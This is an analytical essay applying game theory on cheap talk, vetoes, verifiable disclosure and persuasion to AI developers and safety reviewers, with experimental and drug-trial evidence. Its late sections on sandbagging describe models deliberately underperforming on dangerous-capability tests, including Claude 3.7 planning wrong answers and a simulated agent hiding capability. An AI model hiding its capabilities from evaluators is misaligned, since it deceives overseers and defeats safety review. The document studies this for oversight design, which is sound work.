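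Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) closed that gap in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto Games*, with a method for building every equilibrium of the veto game. It starts with the most dangerous models and works upward:

1. Choose a proposal for the lowest band, such as 0.05. The reviewer accepts it only if the models behind it average at least 0.025, so the band must extend to at least s = 0.05. Let it stop there.
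2. The developer at s = 0.05 wants 0.10 and must be indifferent between the proposals on either side. The next proposal must therefore be 0.15. The reviewer accepts it only if the models behind it average at least 0.075, so this band must extend to at least s = 0.10. Let it stop there too.
3. The developer at s = 0.10 wants exactly 0.15. From this point on, every developer can propose its favourite level, s + 0.05. The reviewer can work out s from the proposal and accepts.

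In this equilibrium, a developer at s = 0.07 wants 0.12 but asks for 0.15, because the reviewer would refuse 0.12. The developers that would gain from getting 0.12 are those with s between 0.035 and 0.085, and their average s is 0.06. Twice that is 0.12, so the reviewer has no reason to prefer accepting the request to refusing it.

Different choices of proposals and stopping points give different equilibria, and this game has far more equilibria than the talk game. Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that the equilibrium built here is the most informative when refusal means no release. In that equilibrium, the reviewer's loss is b² + ⅔b³, or 0.00258. They also prove that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the most informative in the setting Dessein studied, where the fallback is an intermediate level, so Dessein's conclusion holds there.

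Developers' talk was most precise about the most dangerous models, but with the veto the reviewer learns s only roughly for the most dangerous tenth of models and exactly for the rest. Proposals are vague near the fallback, where the reviewer might prefer to refuse. If refusal left an earlier release in force at 0.4, developers would be vague about models between 0.35 and 0.55 and exact about the rest.

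### Talk, veto and full delegation

Under full delegation, the developer chooses the access level. It always picks s + b, so the reviewer always loses b², or 0.0025 when the bias is 0.05. The table compares the reviewer's expected loss under the three arrangements, using the most informative equilibrium for talk and for the veto.

| Bias b | Bands possible with talk | Talk | Veto | Full delegation |
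|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0107 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0453 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0625 |

With talk, the reviewer keeps control but is poorly informed. With delegation, the decision uses everything the developer knows but always exceeds the reviewer's ideal by b. In this example, the reviewer loses more from poor information than from that excess, as long as talk conveys anything. Delegation remains better for the reviewer than deciding with no information until b reaches about 0.29. The developer also prefers delegation, because it loses nothing that way, whereas it loses 0.018 under talk at b = 0.05.

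On the most dangerous models, the reviewer does better under talk than under delegation or the veto. For the 13% of models that developers describe as "high risk" under talk, the reviewer's average loss is 0.0015 under talk, 0.0025 under delegation and 0.0031 under the veto. A reviewer that cares far more about these models than about the rest could therefore reasonably prefer talk, even though the average loss under talk across all models is six times as high.

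The choice between veto and delegation is close, and small changes can reverse it. Marino found in 2007 that a veto could do better, apparently contradicting Dessein. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the difference to assumptions about which cases are common. In the example, the veto does better than delegation for models below s = 0.05, because their developers have to accept 0.05. It does worse for models between 0.05 and 0.10, whose developers ask for 0.15. If levels within each band remain equally likely, the veto does better overall when the lower band holds more than twice as many models as the upper one. A veto is therefore most useful when many models are too dangerous to release.

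Lubensky and Schmidbauer also point out that the most informative equilibrium isn't quite the best one for the reviewer. If the reviewer refused every proposal above 0.95, developers with the safest models would settle for that level, and the reviewer's loss would fall to 0.0024, just below its loss under delegation. But the reviewer would then have to infer from a proposal of 0.97 that the model was too dangerous to release at all, even though only developers with very safe models would gain from making that proposal.

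The reviewer must also be unable to amend a proposal. When it reads a proposal of 0.55, it knows that s is 0.50 and would like to allow only 0.50. If it can attach conditions, the developer will expect it to do so and start exaggerating, and the proposal will again be only talk. A reviewer that can only veto can therefore be better informed than one that can adjust every plan. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the House can commit to its procedure, but commitment is easier for a legislature with standing rules than for a reviewer negotiating in private.

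Letting the developer propose the access level is much more dangerous if the developer wants full release whatever the facts. It would then propose 1, full release, for every model. The average safe level is 0.5, and a proposal of twice that is the most the reviewer will accept, so the reviewer accepts. The reviewer's expected loss is 0.333, the same as from blocking every model and four times what it would lose by ignoring the developer and setting access at 0.5. Kim and colleagues find that this kind of proposer does best by revealing nothing, as long as the veto holder always wants some movement away from the status quo.

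Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply their results to a doctor who earns more from heavier treatment. The patient can refuse the treatment but can't choose another. The doctor overtreats and also misstates the diagnosis to avoid a refusal, and the lost information can harm the patient more than the extra treatment does. In the example with b = 0.05, however, the bias causes almost all of the reviewer's loss, and vague proposals add only 0.00008.

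### When the reviewer has the private information

A reviewer may be the only one who knows how much risk it will tolerate, even if the evidence about a model is public. Matthews (1989) studied this situation in *Veto Threats*, where a president knows which bills are acceptable but Congress doesn't. The president speaks first, Congress makes one proposal, and the president accepts or vetoes it.

Suppose the developer wants an access level of 1, and the reviewer's preferred level, v, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the reviewer knows v. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual access level and the one it prefers. If the two sides don't communicate beforehand, the developer's best proposal is 2/3, and the reviewer refuses it whenever v is below 1/3.

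If the reviewer can speak before the developer proposes, then in equilibrium a reviewer with v above 0.79 says that it is flexible, the developer proposes 1, and the reviewer accepts. A reviewer with a lower v threatens to refuse an ambitious plan, and the developer proposes a compromise of 0.59. If v is below 0.29, the reviewer refuses even that. Matthews proves that whenever talk in this game is informative, the veto holder indicates which of two groups it belongs to, and only the compromise is ever vetoed. A developer may find it unreasonable when its concession is refused, but it conceded because it was dealing with a stricter reviewer.

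Both sides gain from the threat. The developer's expected loss falls from 0.407 to 0.379, and the reviewer's from 0.037 to 0.023. The developer can do even better by offering a choice of plans. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) look for the best of all possible procedures for the proposer. In this example, the best procedure is to offer every level from 0 to 1 and let the reviewer pick. The reviewer then gets exactly what it wants, and the developer's expected loss falls to 0.333 because it no longer risks a refusal. Kartik and colleagues also find that the proposer should offer a narrower choice when the veto holder is more likely to agree with the proposer.

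Some developers also have a veto, because they can reject terms they dislike. *Strategic Information Transmission with Sender's Approval* (Forges and Renault, 2020) analyses talk when the sender can reject the receiver's decision and leave, which would hurt the receiver badly. The paper discusses work by Shimizu, who added the option to leave to the Crawford–Sobel game and found that talk could be informative even when the conflict of interest was fairly large. This model might describe a developer that could release its AI in a country that requires no review. It fits less well if the developer would shelve the AI instead, because a safety reviewer has less reason to fear that.

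### An experiment on the Crawford–Sobel game

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), Cai and Wang tested the theory in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, the sender saw a number that was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned the most, 110 points, by matching the number. The sender earned more the closer the action was to the number plus a bias, d.

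Cai and Wang set d at 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. Most of their subjects were undergraduates, and each of the three main sessions had 28 or 32 people. No two subjects played each other more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. The payoffs were public, and after each round both players saw the true number. The table shows how strongly messages and actions correlated with the true number, next to the highest correlation the theory allows. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

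| Bias d | Most the sender can reveal in theory | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, observed | Number and action, predicted | Number and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is at most 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

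As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information as the bias grew. But at every bias above 0.5, they revealed more than they could in any equilibrium. At d = 4, their messages should have carried no information, yet the correlation between message and true number was 0.39. Receivers also trusted the messages too much. The correlation between message and action at that bias was 0.54 instead of the predicted zero.

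This trust lowered receivers' scores. At d = 4, they averaged 65.8 points, though they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Receivers would have scored higher by reading the messages more sceptically. When a sender reported 5 at this bias, the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1. By the frequencies Cai and Wang report, a receiver who responded to that message with 3 would have averaged about 80 points, against about 70 for one who responded with 5. A reviewer may therefore do best to discount a biased report heavily, even where, in theory, they should ignore it.

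Cai and Wang attribute the pattern to differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. More calculating senders exaggerate by the amount of the bias, and more calculating receivers subtract that amount. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated version. Behaviour showed no clear trend over 31 rounds. Giving senders only a noisy signal of the number made no noticeable difference, which suggests that receivers weren't just deferring to an expert.

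*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reviews 25 years of such experiments and finds good support for the prediction that a larger bias reduces communication, but little or none for the specific messages and actions that the theory predicts. It is uncertain how much of the subjects' honesty would carry over to companies. Average earnings in Cai and Wang's sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, and a company with a major release at stake has far more reason to work out which exaggeration would benefit it most.

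## Test results the developer can show or withhold

Suppose the developer has run a test that measures θ exactly. The result is hard evidence, and the developer can either show it to the reviewer or say nothing. The test is free, and the reviewer knows the developer has run it. The developer still wants approval whatever the result, and the approval threshold is again t = 0.4.

### Why silence counts against the developer

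The reviewer approves a model if it sees a result of 0.4 or less and blocks it if the result is higher. If the reviewer also approved models when the developer showed no result, every developer with a result above 0.4 would withhold it, and those results average 0.7. Even if all the developers with safer models withheld their results too, the average would fall only to 0.5, which is still above 0.4. The reviewer therefore blocks a model when the developer shows no result, so developers with results of 0.4 or less have to show them to get approval.

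The reviewer approves the same 40% of models it would approve if it could see θ directly, and gets the full payoff of 0.08. When the developer could only make claims, the reviewer blocked every model and got 0. Developers with safe models also gain, and developers with dangerous models are no worse off.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with a seller of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and the label may be vague but not false. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If the label is blank, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

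The argument takes more steps when the reviewer chooses a level of access. Suppose the developer wants as much access as it can get, and the reviewer grants the average of the safe levels, s, of the models that might be behind a report. If nobody showed a result, every model would get 0.5. Developers whose models had s above 0.5 would do better by showing their results. The remaining models would average 0.25, so developers with s above 0.25 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with the most dangerous model possible had no reason to show its result. Economists call this *unravelling*.

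In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, such as those between a salesman and a customer or a regulated firm and its regulator. He described the listener's attitude as "extreme skepticism". His definition of full disclosure requires only that the speaker hide nothing that would change the decision. In the yes-or-no example, developers with models at 0.5 and 0.95 can both stay silent, and the reviewer never learns which is which.

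The size of the developer's bias no longer matters. A developer that wanted to deploy every model below 0.9 couldn't get any approved on its word alone, but it can now get its safe models approved by showing their test results. A developer with a limit of 0.7 may be worse off, because its word alone used to be enough to get 70% of models approved. Once developers show results for their safe models, they claim "low risk" without evidence only for models between 0.4 and 0.7, so the reviewer stops believing the claim. Approvals fall to 40%, while the reviewer's payoff rises from 0.035 to 0.08.

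Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free and anyone can check the claims, requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. But he limited this to evidence that is easy to communicate. A doctor might have to give a patient years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers, so the patient can't use that evidence, however good it is.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only part of the evidence. If a seller has ten results and the buyer has time for three, the seller shows the three best, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. To make this inference, the buyer has to know that there were ten. Suppose a noisy test of a model gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the developer shows only its lowest score. That score averages 0.33 if the developer ran the test twice and 0.09 if it ran the test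 ten times. A reviewer who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell how reassuring a score of 0.2 is.

Unravelling is also less certain when the reviewer is more lenient. At t = 0.6, if every developer stayed silent, the average model would be at 0.5 and the reviewer would approve them all. Developers with safe models would then gain nothing by showing their results, so everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because any small advantage from showing a good result, such as a quicker review, would lead those developers to show it. The models of developers who stayed silent would then average 0.8, and the reviewer would block them. From here on, we assume that developers with good results show them.

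### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin tested this reasoning in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or said nothing, and the receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 shows it, and receivers respond to silence by guessing 1.

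The senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender withheld a number.

If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender stays silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by withholding their numbers, which average only 1.5. The receivers will keep overestimating until someone shows them the withheld numbers, and a safety reviewer may wait years for that feedback.

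How much this mistake hurts a reviewer depends on its threshold, t. A reviewer that infers nothing from a developer's silence estimates that models with no reported result average 0.5. At t = 0.4, it still blocks these models, so it loses nothing. At t = 0.6, it approves all of them, and its payoff falls from 0.18 to 0.10. The true average is 0.8, but the reviewer doesn't need to be fully sceptical to avoid this loss, because it will block these models as long as its estimate is above 0.6.

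*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017) compared verifiable and unverifiable messages in an experiment with 384 people. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red ball, and the sender learned which ball it had drawn. The sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red, while the receiver won $2 for a correct guess. The sender could say anything in some sessions, but could only tell the truth or stay silent in others.

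In the sessions closest to the game described here, the sender's message came from a plan announced in advance only 20% of the time. When senders could say anything, the correlation between the ball and the guess was 0.09, where theory predicts 0. When they could stay silent but not lie, it was 0.80, where theory predicts 1. It would have been 0.89 if receivers had made the best use of the messages, so senders and receivers each caused about half of the shortfall. Evidence that senders couldn't forge therefore made a very large difference, even though some senders hid it and some receivers misread their silence.

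### When the developer may have no result

Unravelling depends on the reviewer knowing that there is a result to show. Milgrom pointed out that in his proof the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left open the case where the buyer can't. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used that case to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price. Investors can't be sure that a silent manager has a forecast, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

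Let q be the chance that a developer holds a test result. The reviewer can't tell whether a silent developer has one, and at t = 0.4 this makes it more cautious than it would like to be. Models without a result average 0.5 and models with a bad result average 0.7. Both averages are above t, so the reviewer blocks any model whose developer stays silent, whatever q is. It approves only the safe models whose developers can prove they are safe, and its payoff is 0.08q.

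At t = 0.6, developers with bad results can benefit from the confusion. There are two groups of silent developers:

- A share 1 − q of all developers have no result. Their models average 0.5.
- A share 0.4q have a result above 0.6 and withhold it. Their models average 0.8.

The average θ among silent developers is therefore

(0.5(1 − q) + 0.8 × 0.4q) / (1 − q + 0.4q) = (0.5 − 0.18q) / (1 − 0.6q).

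The reviewer approves after silence if this is at most 0.6. Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.18q ≤ 0.6 − 0.36q, which means 0.18q ≤ 0.1, or

q ≤ 5/9.

| Chance that the developer holds a result (q) | Average θ behind silence | Decision after silence | Models approved | Reviewer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | Approve | 100% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.54 | Approve | 100% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.59 | Approve | 100% | 0.10 |
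| 75% | 0.66 | Block | 45% | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.73 | Block | 54% | 0.162 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Block | 60% | 0.18 |

If fewer than 5/9 of developers have test results, the reviewer gains nothing from the tests. Even when half of the developers know exactly how dangerous their models are, the reviewer approves every model and gets a payoff of 0.10, the same as if nobody had tested. Just above 5/9, the reviewer starts to block models whose developers show no result. Its payoff barely changes at first, but developers that really have no result lose the approval that a completely uninformed reviewer would have given them. They would like to prove that they have no result, but usually can't.

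When the reviewer chooses a level of access, the developers that hide are the ones with the most dangerous models. Suppose again that the developer wants as much access as possible. There is a cut-off, c, such that developers with s above c show their results and those below it stay silent. A developer exactly at c must be indifferent, so silence must bring access of c. Setting c equal to the average safe level among silent developers gives

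c = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If 75% of developers hold a result (q = 0.75), the cut-off c is 1/3. A developer whose model has a safe level of 0.05 can then stay silent and get access of 0.33. The cut-off falls slowly as q rises. Even when 99% of developers hold a result, c is 0.09, so the developers with the most dangerous 9% of models still withhold their results. A reviewer can't rule out hidden bad results just because almost every developer tests.

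### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in journals

Drug trials give an unusually clear record of which results companies show when they have a choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to register every trial it intends to use to support an application, and to state in advance how it will analyse the data. The company must then report the results using that method and hand over the raw data. Doctors, by contrast, mostly see the results that journals publish.

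Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the published literature. The reviews covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, and the researchers searched for a publication that matched each trial.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive against it | Not published | Total |
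|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but a doctor who read every published paper would have put the figure at 94%. Publication also inflated the drugs' average advantage over placebo by about a third, from 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data to 0.41 in the journals. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

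Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were negative or questionable. A doctor who knew of a trial but couldn't find it in print could therefore have been almost certain that it hadn't shown a clear benefit. Most doctors had no list of trials to compare with the journals, so, like Dye's investors, they couldn't tell an undisclosed result from one that didn't exist.

In each of the 11 trials published as positive, the drug had no significant effect on the outcome the company had named in advance. The papers highlighted another result instead, and nine left out the original outcome. Since this can be done without forging data, a test result is hard evidence only if the developer can't choose afterwards which measurement counts as the result.

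Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected them, so the figures don't measure only the companies' concealment. The figures also cover only drugs that the FDA later approved.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, using 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same method. Selective publication inflated the apparent effect of the newer drugs by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

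Public registration of trials had become much more common by the time of the newer drugs. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a US law of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials. Readers can learn from a registry which results to ask for, so a missing result is easier to interpret. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part, but note that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants could have had a similar effect. Enforcement was weak, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines went uncollected. Turner and colleagues' sample is also small, and when they counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared.

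### Choosing not to test

Developers can often choose whether to run a test. Suppose the reviewer can see whether the developer has run it and what it found. At t = 0.6, the reviewer approves an untested model because the average model is at 0.5, which is below t. Testing would reduce the developer's chance of approval from 100% to 60%, so a developer that always wants approval won't test, even if the test is free. The reviewer then gets 0.10 instead of the 0.18 it would get if the developer tested.

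At a threshold of t = 0.4, the reviewer blocks untested models, so testing raises the chance of approval from zero to 40%. A stricter reviewer can therefore get a higher payoff than a more lenient one. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.49 gets tests and a payoff of 0.12, while one with a threshold of 0.6 gets no tests and a payoff of 0.10, even though it values each deployment more.

The result changes if developers can test in secret. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied this case in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) and found that a duty to disclose test results can leave buyers with less information. The example at t = 0.6 shows why.

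Without a duty to disclose, a developer can test in secret, show a good result and say nothing about a bad one. If the reviewer approved silent developers, every developer would test, because a secret test could only help. The reviewer therefore concludes that a silent developer has tested its model and found θ above 0.6, and blocks deployment. Developers can then get approval only by testing and showing a good result, and the reviewer's payoff is 0.18. Developers would be better off if they could all promise not to test, but nobody could check the promise.

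Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose any result they have, and they comply. A developer that says "we haven't tested" must be telling the truth, so the reviewer puts its model at 0.5 and approves it. Testing could only put that approval at risk, so developers stop testing and the reviewer's payoff falls to 0.10. The duty to disclose doesn't have this effect at t = 0.4, because a developer that admits it hasn't tested gets nothing. When the reviewer would approve untested models, a duty to disclose is a poor substitute for a duty to test.

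*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) finds that being able to prove more can leave a sender worse off when it secretly chooses what to learn. Once listeners know that the sender could have proved good news, they doubt its claims of ignorance.

Steven Shavell added the cost of testing in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). In his model, the cost differs between sellers and buyers can't see it. Some silent sellers are uninformed, so buyers can't tell them from sellers who are withholding bad news. The right to withhold bad news makes testing more attractive. In the access example where three-quarters of developers test, a silent developer gets access of 1/3. A developer that tests gets its safe level if that is above 1/3, and 1/3 otherwise, which averages 0.56. That is 0.22 more than it would get without testing. If developers had to disclose every result,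 tested and untested models would both get 0.5 on average, so testing would bring no extra access.

Shavell concluded that sellers have too much incentive to acquire information when disclosure is voluntary, and that it is generally desirable to require them to disclose it. Some of what they spend on information only helps them get a better price. If the information makes the product more valuable, sellers who must disclose it still have a reason to acquire it, because buyers will pay for the improvement. Under a similar duty, a model developer might keep testing if the results showed it how to make the model safer and so win more access. It would have much less reason to test for a danger it can't fix.

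Matthews and Postlewaite's result is more worrying for a safety reviewer than Shavell's, because the reviewer wants the information itself. Shavell's sellers can waste money by testing too much, but in the example above the reviewer's whole gain comes from tests the developer would rather not run.

### Tests that the developer designs

A developer that has to test may still be able to choose the test. At t = 0.4, its best choice is a test that shows only whether θ is at most 0.8. The outcome is then the same as under the binding reporting rule described earlier. The developer deploys 80% of its models, twice as many as with an exact test, and the reviewer gets 0. The developer doesn't need a binding promise here, because it never learns whether its model is at 0.2 or 0.7 and so has nothing more precise to report.

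No other test gets more models approved than this one. The reviewer approves the models that pass only if their average danger is 0.4 or less, so the developer gets the most models through by starting with the safest and adding more dangerous ones until the average reaches that limit. Every result is true, and the reviewer understands the test perfectly. It still approves models between 0.4 and 0.8 because it can't tell them apart from the safer ones.

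Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the general theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their main example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge convicts if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty, and 30% of defendants are guilty. Suppose the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases.

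The reviewer does better if the developer is unsure how strict the reviewer is. Suppose t is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4, and only the reviewer knows which. A pass mark of 0.8 would satisfy only the more lenient reviewer, so the developer could expect approval for 40% of its models. With a pass mark of 0.6, the passing models average 0.3 and either reviewer approves them, so the developer chooses 0.6 and gets approval for 60%. The stricter reviewer still gets 0, but the more lenient one gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, three-quarters of what it would get by seeing θ.

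A developer that has run an exact test might get the same outcome by releasing only part of the result. Suppose it can prove that θ is at most 0.8 without showing the exact figure, and every developer below 0.8 does so. Their models average 0.4, so the reviewer approves them. A developer with a model at 0.3 then gains nothing by proving the lower figure, because it is already sure of approval. Grossman's seller, by contrast, gets a higher price for every extra apple, so the buyer can infer that a seller who doesn't prove a higher count doesn't have one. A reviewer that accepts partial results can therefore lose the whole benefit of an exact test, unless showing the full result brings the developer some small advantage.

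Fréchette and colleagues also tested the effect of letting senders commit. In some sessions, the sender chose a reporting plan, the receiver saw it, and the sender could not change it afterwards. The theory predicts that commitment raises the correlation between ball and guess from 0 to 0.5 when the sender can say anything, and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 when the sender can't lie. The observed correlations moved in those directions but by much less, from 0.09 to 0.21 and from 0.80 to 0.67.

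A committed sender that can't lie should never reveal a red ball. If it stays silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, the receiver will be willing to guess red when it hears nothing. Many people revealed the red ball anyway, and senders overall did so 51% of the time.

The reviewer also has to know which test the developer ran. If the reviewer sees the word "pass" but not the pass mark, the developer will raise the mark from 0.8 to 0.9, and then to 1. The reviewer expects this and stops treating a pass as evidence.

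Escudé analyses this problem with an example in which a project is good with probability 1/4. The sender gets 3 if the listener is at least 80% sure that the project is good, 1 if the listener is between 40% and 80% sure, and 0 otherwise. If the listener can see the sender's test, the best test for the sender has about a 31% chance of leaving the listener 80% sure, and the sender gets 0.94 on average.

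Now suppose the listener can't see the test, and the sender can show only a certificate that the project is at least 50% likely to be good. The listener reads the certificate as exactly 50%, the minimum, even if the sender wants it read as 80%, because an easier test would produce the certificate more often and the listener couldn't tell the difference. The sender obtains the certificate half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A second certificate that requires 90% certainty would raise this average to 0.83, although the sender would obtain it only 28% of the time. A developer may therefore benefit from a stricter standard of proof when nobody can observe its tests.

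Escudé also finds that the listener does best when the sender can prove that the project is certainly good but can't prove anything less conclusive. The sender then learns everything and reveals it. Because a promising but incomplete result doesn't help, the sender has no reason to stop testing early. For an AI model, this would require a test that could prove beyond any doubt that the model is safe.

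## Capability that can be hidden but not faked

So far the developer's test has measured θ exactly, but real tests are more reliable at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been given poor tools, too few attempts or badly worded instructions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

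One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says it is widely accepted that tests can establish only a minimum for a model's capability.

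### Evidence that can only lose an approval

In the numerical example, a developer whose model has θ = 0.7 can now prove that θ is at least 0.7. It can also hold back its best results and prove only that θ is at least 0.3, or prove nothing. It can never prove that θ is at most 0.7 or any other number below 1.

Grossman's apple seller also claimed only that a box held "at least" some number of apples. Buyers still learned the exact count because the seller wanted them to think the box was full, which would get him a better price. The developer wants the reviewer to think the model can do very little, so evidence that it has at least a certain level of capability can only hurt the developer's chances of approval.

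Suppose again that t = 0.4 and the developer wants approval whatever the capability level. Anything it can show about a model at 0.3, it could also show about a model at 0.7, because the stronger model can fail the same tests. A more dangerous model therefore has at least as good a chance of approval as a safer one, so the average capability of approved models would be at least 0.5. This is above the threshold, so the reviewer blocks every model, as it did when the developer could only make claims. Committing to a rule in advance doesn't help the reviewer, because developers would choose their reports to suit the rule and the same argument would apply.

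A developer that wants to deploy only models below 0.7 can still win approval through its claims alone, but its test results add nothing to those claims. A more lenient reviewer, with t = 0.6, still approves every model, because developers with dangerous models withhold their results.

### Sandbagging by developers and by models

Companies in other industries have rigged tests of their own products. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it was over. Similarly, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that an AI developer could train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. A less blatant method would be to stop testing after a low score.

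A model may also underperform without instruction from its developer. Kovařík and colleagues quote the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 from one test. According to the test's documentation, a high biology score would prevent deployment. The model planned to give enough wrong answers to stay below the 50% cut-off, but then submitted the correct ones instead.

Underperformance can mislead a reviewer even when it isn't strategic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks that looked like capabilities research. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence that this was strategic and suggested that the model judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. Anyone who measured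 its coding ability only on the safety tasks would still have underestimated it by more than a third.

Cut-offs give a strategic model a reason to hide its capabilities. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulates an agent that prefers dangerous actions and faces 50 test tasks. The evaluator releases it only if its total danger score stays below a limit. Its favourite action scores 78 danger points on average, and the safest scores 2. With a limit of 1,000, the agent takes its favourite action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then mixes in milder ones. With a limit of 200, it turns to the safest action sooner and sticks to it more closely. The stricter limit gives the evaluator less evidence of what the agent can do.

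### A cap for each report

Bergemann and colleagues ask how much a reviewer can still learn when capability can be hidden but not faked. The reporter in their model is an AI system, and the reviewer is the human who decides what it may do. The game runs as follows:

1. The human commits to a cap for each capability the AI might report. The cap could be a spending limit or a restriction on the tools it may use.
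2. The AI, whose capability c is the largest action it can take, makes its report through its test scores. It can imitate any less capable system by failing tests, but it can't imitate a more capable one.
3. The AI learns the right action for the situation, x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human wants x and the AI wants x + b. The AI takes the action it wants unless its capability or the cap stops it.

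The human's loss is the square of the distance between the AI's action and x. If the human knew the AI's capability and bias, it would choose the cap, a, by weighing two effects of raising it slightly. When x is above a, a higher cap lets the AI get closer to the right action. When x is between a − b and a, the AI already does too much, and a higher cap lets it do more. Over all situations, the net gain per unit of increase is

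(1 − a)² − b².

This is zero at a = 1 − b, so a more biased AI needs a tighter cap. An AI with capability below 1 − b never reaches that cap. If an AI with capability c has bias b(c), its ideal cap is therefore the smaller of c and 1 − b(c).

The AI always prefers a higher cap. If reporting a lower capability brought a higher cap, the AI would understate its capability, so caps can rise with reported capability but can't fall. It follows that the human does as well as if they knew the AI's capability if and only if the ideal cap never falls as capability rises (Bergemann and colleagues' Proposition 3).

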